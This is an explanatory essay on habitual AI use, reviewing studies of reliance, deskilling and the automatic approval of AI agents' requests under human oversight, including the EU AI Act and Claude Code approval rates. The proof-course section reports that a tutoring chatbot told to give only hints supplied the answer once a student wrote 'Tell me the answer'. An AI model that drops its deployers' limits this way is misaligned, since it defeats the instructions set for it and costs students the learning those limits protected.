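The test assumes that people who are not acting from habit will use AI less once they see that its help has lost its value. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that they do, but only slightly. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The experimenters showed each participant one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

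Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it got right. For each task the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best to bid exactly what using the tool is worth to them, because a lower bid could make them miss a price worth paying and a higher one could make them overpay.

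The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. A person who expected the same failure rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents, while this person's would have fallen by 20. The smaller drop may have been reasonable, because participants had to write their own prompts, so the tool's record was only part of what they had to judge.

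Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones. Average bids were 23 cents after simple failures and 25 cents after complex ones, which was not a significant difference. If people form one general impression of a tool instead of learning which tasks it fails at, they will keep consulting it on those tasks even without a habit. The experiment is consistent with people forming such a general impression but wasn't designed to show it.

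The bids are weak evidence about habit because nobody in the experiment had used this tool before, and having to name a price makes people think about whether they want it.

A field experiment came closer to everyday use. Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to try Bing and, for some of them, reversed the order of its search results. These users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's market share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with no fall or with a fall of 9 points. This might be insensitivity to a devalued product. But Bing was new to most of these people, the payment gave them a reason to put up with it at first, and scrolling to the bottom of a page takes little effort.

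### Paying people to stop

Two of the same economists had earlier used payments to reveal social media habits. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. About a quarter of the participants, chosen at random, were offered $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150.

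During those three weeks, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used them for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. If people had been judging each session on its merits, use should have gone straight back to normal, because the apps were as attractive as ever.

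The economists represent habit as a stock of past use that makes present use more appealing:

s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t))

Here s is the stock, x is use during a three-week period, and ρ is the share of their total that carries over to the next period. The payments lowered x, which lowered the next period's stock and so reduced use again.

The three reductions give a rough idea of how fast such a habit fades. The second reduction was about a third of the first (19 ÷ 56 = 0.34), and the third was nearly two thirds of the second (12 ÷ 19 = 0.63). The second ratio is higher because by then the stock was already low and people were also adding less to it. If use changes in proportion to the stock, the difference between the two ratios equals ρ, so ρ is about 0.29. Without any further use, about 70% of the stock would disappear every three weeks.

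People can evidently be aware of a habit and still behave as if they weren't. Participants predicted the later reductions quite accurately, so they seem to have known that they had a habit. But they cut back little, if at all, in the three weeks between hearing about the payments and being able to earn them, although starting early would have made the money easier to earn.

People may also keep using an app less because their preferences have changed. A woman paid to avoid Instagram for three weeks may discover that she likes reading in bed and choose to use Instagram less afterwards. Economists would still call this habit formation, since their definition requires only that use today raises demand tomorrow, not that a cue triggers a response without a decision.

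In the closest trial with AI, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants completely, about half of them for 14 days and the rest for one day. Most used AI mainly for practical tasks. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group reported spending significantly less time on AI than the one-day group.

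The usage records don't clearly support this. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, those in the 14-day group used ChatGPT for an average of 68 minutes less in the two weeks after the experiment than in a two-week period before it. This change didn't differ significantly from the one-day group's. The 14-day group may have cut down on other assistants, which the ChatGPT records don't cover. Or they may have felt they ought to report using AI less because they had been paid $80 to abstain.

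Even perfect records would not have shown whether people were consulting the AI out of habit or for good reason. If people go straight back to their old level of use after a two-week break, an economist will conclude that they had little habit, while a psychologist might conclude that they had a strong one that resumed as soon as the cue returned. A lasting reduction is ambiguous too. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas instead, and they may have decided that they preferred doing so.

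Zhao and colleagues were studying loneliness, not habit, so they had no reason to separate useful consultations from needless ones. We would learn much more about habit if the experiment were repeated with the two measured separately. If two weeks without AI weakened a habit, needless consultations should fall more than useful ones, and the gap in the devaluation test should widen.

### Taking the AI away

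Removing the AI is a second kind of test, which can show whether a person needs it and whether she opens it out of habit. If the analyst's chatbot fails one morning, she can write her emails without it, but she may still open it for each new email even though she knows it's down. The bookkeeper's Polish invoices would pile up until her translation system returned, even if she never tried to open it.

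Getting less done without a chatbot is evidence of dependence, whereas trying to open it despite knowing it is unavailable is evidence of habit. A program that blocks the chatbot could record each attempt to open the page. The first attempt of the day should probably not count, since people may be checking whether the chatbot works again.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came close to recording such impulses. The researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to go without chatbots for four working days and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. The diaries contain 200 entries, but this count can't show how often the urge arose, because the researchers asked each person for at least five entries a day, and that minimum adds up to exactly 200.

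Most of the accounts that Oh and colleagues published are about dependence. Participants put tasks off until the study was over, underestimated how long work would take, and accepted lower standards. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without understanding it. Others described pressure, including a student whose professor had told him to use a chatbot to get paperwork over with. An urge may come from any of these sources, and a diary would separate them better if it also included the question, "Had you started to open the chatbot before you remembered?"

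Ten people chosen because they used chatbots heavily can't show how common any of this is. Many more people lost access in Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for four weeks from the end of March 2023 because the data protection authority had acted on privacy grounds. Two teams compared what programmers in Italy and in nearby countries did on GitHub, a website where people store and share code.

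Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used data on 88,022 people and found that Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among novices and did not change significantly among intermediate or advanced programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 people over a shorter period. They found no significant change in output overall, but a rise among the less experienced.

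| | Bonabi and colleagues | Kreitmeir and Raschky |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the ban studied | All four weeks | First four working days |
| Compared with | France and Portugal | Austria, France and Spain |
| Measure of output | Number of code changes, proposals and new projects each week | Whether a person produced anything on a given day |
| Less experienced users | Newest quarter of accounts: output fell 15.2% | Accounts from 2017 or later: chance of output rose about 2 points, from 23% |
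| More experienced users | No significant change | No significant change in output, but they resolved fewer reported problems |

In Bonabi and colleagues' own data, output was already about 8% lower in the first week, so their suggestion that four days were too few to see the ban's effects can't be the whole explanation. The difference in measures may matter more. A novice who lost ChatGPT might work on more days but finish less on each, which would count as a rise in one study and a fall in the other. The two teams also disagree about whether Italians could switch to another general-purpose chatbot. Bonabi and colleagues state that there was none, while Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Claude and Bard were still accessible.

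If the 15.2% fall is right, it is evidence that some novices were dependent on ChatGPT. Their output had not fully recovered four weeks later, but it should have risen above normal if they had only postponed work until ChatGPT came back, as some of the diary writers did. The figure is also an average over all novices, including any who had never used ChatGPT, so the effect on users was probably larger. Kreitmeir and Raschky's result points the other way. They suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty code or distracting them.

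Neither result is evidence about habit. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy banned it, and GitHub doesn't record whether anyone tried to open it. Kreitmeir and Raschky did find a sudden jump in Italian searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, both of which can disguise a user's location. These were attempts to reach a tool that was no longer available, but they were deliberate, since getting round the ban meant looking up how to do it, installing software and logging in through another country.

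The ban does have one great advantage over the other removal studies, because nobody volunteered for it. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. One diary writer said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. One of METR's programmers completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. The people who would lose most from removal tend to keep themselves, or their hardest tasks, out of the experiment, so studies of volunteers probably underestimate dependence.

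### Why flagging individuals goes wrong

An employer might want to use such tests to find staff who consult AI out of habit. Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees do so, and a test flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity). It will flag 80 habitual users and 90 other employees, so only 47% of the 170 people flagged are habitual users.

The test produces more false alarms than correct flags in this example, even though it seems accurate, because most employees aren't habitual users and even a small error rate among them affects many people. If 30% of employees were habitual users, 77% of the flags would be correct. Testing the 170 flagged people again would help if the second test's errors were independent of the first's. It would flag 64 habitual users and 9 others, so 88% of the flags would be correct, but the firm would now have missed 36 of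 its 100 habitual users. In practice the errors would probably recur. For example, an employee whose manager insists on AI for everything would look habitual both times.

Even 80% and 90% are probably generous, because researchers have no agreed way to establish who is really habitual, so they can't check whether a test is right. People also vary widely. In the social media experiment, the economists' model attributes less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22% of participants and more than an hour for another 32% (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, *Digital addiction*, policy brief, 2026). The average of 48 minutes would be badly wrong for both groups.

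The same test could work well for a whole department. It would flag 17% of the firm's employees, and anyone who knew its error rates could correct that figure to the true share, (17 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 10%. The firm would learn how common habitual use was without accusing anyone.

Testing individuals would also require a lot of surveillance. The app in *Digital Addiction* measured minutes on social media by recording only which program was open every five seconds, not what was on the screen. Zhao and colleagues enforced their ban with software that checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those held on other devices. A devaluation test would need still more, because a person or program would have to judge whether AI could have helped with each task, including those the employee did without opening it. For the analyst, that would mean reading her whole inbox,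 which is full of messages from clients who never agreed to take part.

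## What habitual AI use does to skills

An employer who could identify habitual AI users would still need to know whether the habit harmed them. The usual fear is that they are losing their skills, which can mean at least four things, each of which needs a different test.

### Four ways to do worse without AI

Suppose the analyst's chatbot fails one morning and she writes a bad email to an angry client. She may have lost a skill she had two years ago, or she may still have it but can't face the effort. A colleague who has had a chatbot since her first day at the firm may never have learned to write such emails. The analyst has also forgotten the firm's rules for laying out a formal letter, but the chatbot can supply them and nobody has needed her to remember them for years.

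| Outcome | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|
| An established skill decays | Test the same people unaided before and after a period of AI use, alongside similar people who kept practising |
| A new skill is never learned | Give AI to a random half of a group of beginners while they learn, then test everyone without it |
| Effort falls but ability remains | Give people a good reason to try, such as payment for correct answers, and see whether they recover at once |
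| A skill is dropped because nobody needs it | Check whether anything still depends on it, such as work during outages, spotting the AI's mistakes or learning something harder |

A performance test alone can't identify the last outcome, because someone who has sensibly dropped a skill will fail as badly as someone who has lost one she needs. The two studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban reached different conclusions about whether novice programmers produced less without ChatGPT, but even a clear fall in output wouldn't show which of the four outcomes had occurred.

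*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use show how people apply the skills they already have far better than they show whether anyone is acquiring new ones. An experienced lawyer and a trainee may send a chatbot the same request for a draft contract, but perhaps only the trainee is missing a chance to learn how to write one.

### Fractions, with the AI removed

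*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on what happens just after people lose access to an AI. In the first, 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems that began with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and got harder. About half, chosen at random, had a chatbot for the first 12 problems. It already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed it without warning for the last three problems. All participants could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

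The second experiment repeated this with 667 people, and the third used reading comprehension questions with 201 people. The table shows how the groups did on the final three problems, after the researchers excluded some participants. The effect sizes are in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Effect size | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group | Effect size |
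|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could meet this requirement by copying its answers. The researchers therefore kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the control group, which lost more of its weaker members. If everyone excluded would have failed all three final problems, the full groups would have solved about 55% each, and the 17-point gap would vanish. This assumption is extreme, since some people were excluded only for failing an attention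 check, but it shows how much the gap depends on who was excluded.

Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the chatbot appeared. They also gave the control group a panel of worked solutions and removed it when the other group lost the chatbot, so that both groups saw the screen change. The gap in problems solved fell to 6 points, which is the better estimate for fractions. But losing a chatbot that answers everything may be more annoying than losing three solutions you have already seen, and annoyed people may try less hard.

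### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot.

| Reported use | People | Solved at the end | Skipped at the end | Change in share solved since the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
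| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked the chatbot for answers did worst, and people who asked it for hints did about as well as those who never had it. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, and the researchers say the comparison may not be causal, so it doesn't establish that asking for hints protects people.

The non-users solved 89% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%, although neither group had any help. The non-users were presumably more able or more determined to begin with, since the chatbot can't have improved the work of people who didn't use it. The four groups did not differ significantly on the first test, but it had only three easy fraction problems, too few to detect much. If determined people avoid the chatbot, less determined people may be the ones who ask it for answers, which is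 a good reason for caution when comparing the groups.

### Less effort or less practice?

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability, but people may also skip a problem because they have forgotten how to subtract fractions.

Skipping explains only part of the difference. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 71% in the first experiment and about 79% in the second, while the control group solved about 83% in both. The control group had practised on every earlier problem and saw the correct solution after each mistake. Some of the gap is therefore probably missed learning, as expected when people copy answers.

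Paying people for each correct answer at the end would help to separate a loss of skill from a loss of the will to try. If the AI group then caught up, they had lost only the will to try. Testing everyone again a week later would show whether the effect lasts, which Liu and colleagues say they don't know.

Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working unaided feels harder and they ask for help sooner next time. Asking could then become a habit, but the experiments lasted about 15 minutes and didn't test whether it does.

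### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

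The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, the clinics were not randomly assigned to adopt AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been tired or rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to check this. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the biggest falls, as would happen if those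 rates had been high partly by luck.

Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. That difference could be due to chance. But the AI is supposed to find more growths, so the lower rate adds to the suspicion that the patients or the working conditions had changed.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that their habits might have changed instead. For example, they may have come to wait for the AI's marker and looked less carefully on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. If so, the doctors could still see adenomas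 when they searched for them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and measured the share of patients in whom they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

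| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from roughly 23% (a fall) to 31% (a rise), so the trial can't rule out a modest loss. The interval just excludes a loss as large as the Polish one.

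The Norwegian study isn't an exact replication of the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Reduced effort would explain that pattern better than decayed skill would, but the pattern would also make more sense if the Polish result had nothing to do with AI.

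The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their first and last examinations were about 17 months apart on average, and they should have been improving throughout. The trial couldn't show whether they would have improved more without AI.

### Experienced pilots

Pilots have used automation for much longer than people have used AI assistants. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

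The researchers didn't test the same pilots before their years of automated flying, so the study can't prove that these abilities declined. It does suggest which part of a job to worry about. After two years with a chatbot, an analyst may still write fluent sentences but be slow to see what an angry client wants.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This comes a little closer to measuring the effect of habit than most studies, because it concerns what people did while they had help, not just whether they had it. But mind-wandering isn't a measure of automaticity, and less capable pilots may have been more distractible to begin with.

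### Programmers learning a new library

There is stronger evidence that people fail to learn things when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to do two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic's summary of the trial, *AI assistance coding skills*, gives average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group didn't.

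The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from having to fix them. Finding errors is also the skill a person would need to check AI-written code.

The quiz excluded questions about writing code, partly because an AI can easily correct small errors in wording. That choice required a judgment about which skills still matter. A quiz on exact commands might have shown a bigger loss, but in a skill the programmers could reasonably leave to the AI.

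Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six patterns:

- four had the AI write all the code (average quiz score 39%)
- four began with questions and ended up having it write everything (35%)
- four repeatedly had it fix or check their code (24%)
- two had it write code, then asked questions about the code (86%)
- three asked for code and an explanation together (68%)
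- seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors (65%)

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged 69%, about the same as programmers who had no AI. As with the fractions, nobody assigned people to these patterns, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or already better at learning. One of the groups also had only two people, too few to support much of a conclusion.

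The trial's pilots also show how hard it is to test people without AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were not supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about 25% did after stricter warnings. Some may have pasted in the task out of habit, and others may have wanted to finish sooner. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a service that let them record screens. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use outside help, so some of the scores they treated as unaided may reflect such help.

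### Students learning to write proofs

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, followed 153 students for longer, through a university course on mathematical proof. A random half got access to two AI tools after the first midterm, and the rest got them after the second. One tool was a chatbot that would discuss any mathematics question. The other commented on proofs, but only after the student submitted an attempt.

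While only the first group had the tools, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the comparison group. On the next exam, taken without AI, it scored an estimated 2.47 points lower, with an interval from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 points higher. The tools improved homework scores, but there was no sign that they improved what students could do alone. Students were free to use other resources for homework, so the comparison group may have used other chatbots.

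In the following weeks, when every student in the study had access to the chatbot, each 100 messages a student sent was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the third midterm, after allowing for her score on the second midterm and how confident she had been after the first. But students chose how many messages to send. One who got lost in the new material after the second midterm would have had more to ask about, and would probably have done badly anyway.

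The chatbot may also have taught some students the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues print one exchange in which it confused two quantities in a solution and another in which it misdiagnosed a student's mistake. A student who received a lot of help like this could do worse even if she did all her own thinking.

The number of messages someone sends is also a poor measure of habit, because an hour spent arguing about one proof takes more messages than asking for several answers and copying them.

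### Does routine use make students think less?

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) come closest to asking about habit. They surveyed 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities about their trust in AI, their routine use of it and how they approached their coursework. Students who trusted AI more used it more. Those who used it more reported less reflection (a standardised coefficient of −0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand why things work (−0.21).

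Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine AI use weakens the habit of thinking and leads to still more use. The survey fits that idea, but it fits the reverse equally well, since a student who has never enjoyed puzzling over a problem has more reason to ask a chatbot. A dull course may also make a student both think less and use AI more.

The survey can't show which way the influence runs between AI use and thinking, because students answered all the questions at one time. Choudhuri and colleagues assumed in their statistical model that use influences thinking, and they tested how strong the links were but not their direction. They acknowledge that the study shows associations, not causes, though they write in places that use "affects" students.

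The exact sizes of the links are also uncertain. For example, the paper reports an estimate of −0.39 for the indirect link from trust to reflection, but the interval it gives, −0.54 to −0.45, doesn't include that estimate.

Surveying the same students each term could show whether reflection declines after heavy use begins, and that order would make the cycle more plausible. An experiment would be better, because a student's loss of interest in her degree could affect both her AI use and her reflection over time.

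### Is habit to blame?

None of these studies measured automaticity. At best, they show that people learn less when they get answers from an AI, but not that people learn even less when they do this out of habit rather than by choice.

A habit of consulting AI might harm skills in two ways. People might consult AI more often and so get less practice, or they might think less each time they consult it. Mira and Paul, the two invented accountants from the devaluation test, illustrate the first. In January, both did half of their tasks unaided. By September, Mira had developed a habit and did only 17.5% unaided. Paul had no habit, but he had taken on more complicated clients and did only 26% unaided. A person making sensible decisions could therefore lose most of the practice that Mira lost.

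Mira did lose a different kind of practice, though, because she stopped doing many of the tasks the chatbot was useless for. She may lose little if those are simple tasks she mastered years ago, but if the chatbot is useless for them because they require her own judgement, she may be giving up the practice she most needs.

To find out whether habit makes each consultation more harmful, researchers would have to hold the amount of help constant. They could give two groups of trainees AI for the same tasks for two months. One group would open it the same way every time, as soon as a task arrived. The other would first have to read the task and write down what they needed help with. Researchers could then use a questionnaire on automaticity to check whether the first group had formed a habit, and test both groups without AI to measure what they had learned.

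If both groups did equally well, habit would affect skills only by leading people to use AI more. If the first group did worse, it would probably be because its members hadn't stopped to think before asking. There would still be some doubt about whether the harm came from the habit or from not having read the task.

### When unaided skills hold up

Some people keep or improve their skills while they use AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors who did colonoscopies both with and without AI. Those with high detection rates at the start kept improving in the examinations they did without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. The doctors were also gaining experience, which may explain all of the improvement, but using AI evidently didn't prevent it.

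*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. It distinguishes using AI in place of practice from using it to support practice. Ordinary users whose practice records showed a stronger trace of AI tended to improve more slowly. The paper found no such link among users who had appeared in two leading international contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, those whose practice records shifted more towards showing this trace tended to do better without AI.

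This doesn't show that AI made the successful programmers better. They had to do well without AI to reach the contest, so anyone whose skills had suffered was less likely to be in the group. The paper suggests that the contests screen out people who let AI replace their practice. The finding is still a reason not to judge people by their logs, because two programmers with similar logs may have learned very different amounts.

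### Attempting the task first

The most obvious remedy is to make people try before they get help. In Giebl's experiment with Google, people who tried to answer a question before searching remembered the answer better later. In the proof course, the tool that required an attempt also looked better than the chatbot. Students who used the tool more did slightly better on the exam, though the difference could have been due to chance.

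Chen and colleagues randomised only when students got the two tools, not which one they used. Students willing to write out a proof before asking for help may be the ones who would have learned it anyway. A fair test would randomly give some students only the chatbot and others only the feedback tool.

Another remedy is to have the AI give hints instead of answers. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which an unrestricted chatbot lowered mathematics scores when students later worked without it, and a version with tutoring safeguards reduced this harm. They also describe a 90-minute programming exercise in which neither a tutor that gave hints nor unrestricted ChatGPT significantly improved students' learning. Hints may therefore prevent some of the harm without helping people learn more than they would alone.

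Hints also work only if the chatbot gives nothing more than hints. The chatbot in the proof course had instructions not to give complete steps, but when a student wrote "Tell me the answer", it supplied the factorisation the student was supposed to find. The feedback tool was harder to bypass because it gave no feedback until a student submitted a proof, though a student could presumably have submitted a token attempt.

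People could try to maintain established skills by regularly working without AI, but the Polish study is discouraging. The doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if AI did cause the fall in detection, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

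Trying first has an advantage over the other remedies for someone like the analyst, because it both gives her practice and interrupts the habit. If she has to write two sentences of her own before she can open the chatbot, she has to read the client's email, and she may find that two sentences are enough. Doing this for everything would waste time, so she could apply the rule only to emails from angry clients, which she may one day have to answer alone, and keep using the chatbot to lay out formal letters.

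## What habitual approval does to human oversight

In most of the cases so far, a person asks an AI for help and then uses the answer. Some AI systems now do the work themselves and ask a person only for permission. Someone who grants permission all day may start to do so automatically, just as the analyst came to send replies after a glance. An automatic approval may have more serious consequences, though, if the request is to delete a database or turn down an applicant.

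### What an overseer has to do

Suppose a university uses an AI to recommend which applicants to admit, and an admissions officer must approve each recommendation. The AI recommends rejecting a German applicant with an average grade of 1.3 because it has treated 1 as the worst grade, when in Germany it is the best. To stop the mistake, the officer has to notice that something is odd, understand what the AI has done, judge that its recommendation is wrong, and intervene.

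| Task | How repetition could weaken it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The four-hundredth screen looks like all the others, so she stops looking at the grades | Plant an obvious error and see whether she pauses |
| Understand | She opens fewer files and forgets how German grades work | Ask her to explain a recommendation |
| Judge | The AI has been right for weeks, so she gives it the benefit of the doubt | Point out the grade and ask what she would do |
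| Intervene | Approving takes one click and overriding takes a form, so she clicks before she has finished thinking | Count the errors she mentions but approves anyway |

She has to succeed at all four. If she has a 90% chance of succeeding at each one after succeeding at those before it, she will stop only about two thirds of the AI's mistakes (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

Only some of this is habit, which is most likely to affect whether people notice problems and intervene. Giving a reliable system the benefit of the doubt may be sensible, and someone who forgets how German grades work has lost the skill needed to judge the output.

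### Complacency, bias and habituation

Psychologists have long studied these failures in pilots and other operators. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished automation complacency from automation bias. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, which leads a person to miss faults she would have caught doing the work herself. It occurs mainly when other tasks compete for her attention. Automation bias is a tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. It leads people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm.

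An officer who answers emails instead of checking the AI's recommendations is complacent. If she reads the file, sees the grade of 1.3 and still rejects the applicant because the AI recommended it, she shows automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

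Security researchers use another term, habituation, for when people stop noticing warnings they have seen many times. Repetition weakens a response in habituation but strengthens it in a habit. Repeated permission requests can do both, so that the officer pays less attention to what each request contains while seeing one prompts her more strongly to click "approve".

### What the EU's AI Act requires

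The EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the systems' output, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The Act calls this tendency automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Together, these abilities cover the officer's four tasks.

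The law is right to cover automatic reliance as well as over-reliance, because the officer can't know in advance which recommendation will be bad.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, not to prevent it. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about training and instructions, awareness alone will achieve little. The duty also falls on the company that supplies the system, although the university controls some causes of the bias, such as the officer's workload. Regulators would struggle to enforce the duty, too. To prove that the officer was biased, they would need to know the right decision, and for an applicant with middling grades and a moving essay there may not be one.

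Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed it just before it was due to take effect. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by area of use, such as education and asylum, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, it will apply from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

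One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The bodies writing them missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and the delay leaves time for that.

### Approving commands and approving plans

The admissions tool would count as high-risk, but most software that asks for permission would not. The best data on habitual approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many people approve "reflexively".

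The 97% figure proves little by itself, as does the share of a chatbot's answers that a person accepts. Suppose two programmers, Nadia and Tom, each receive 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous and 25 are harmless but unwanted. Nadia rejects exactly those 30, while Tom rejects 30 at random without reading any. Both approve 97%, but Tom will probably stop none of the dangerous requests.

The contrast with plans is better evidence, because it shows that users don't approve everything. But users can find more to dislike in a plan. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she wants a simpler design, whereas she has nothing to object to in a request to list the files in a folder.

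People may also have decided to leave the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used AI to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who delegates the "how" on purpose will approve most commands without much thought, and would say so if asked.

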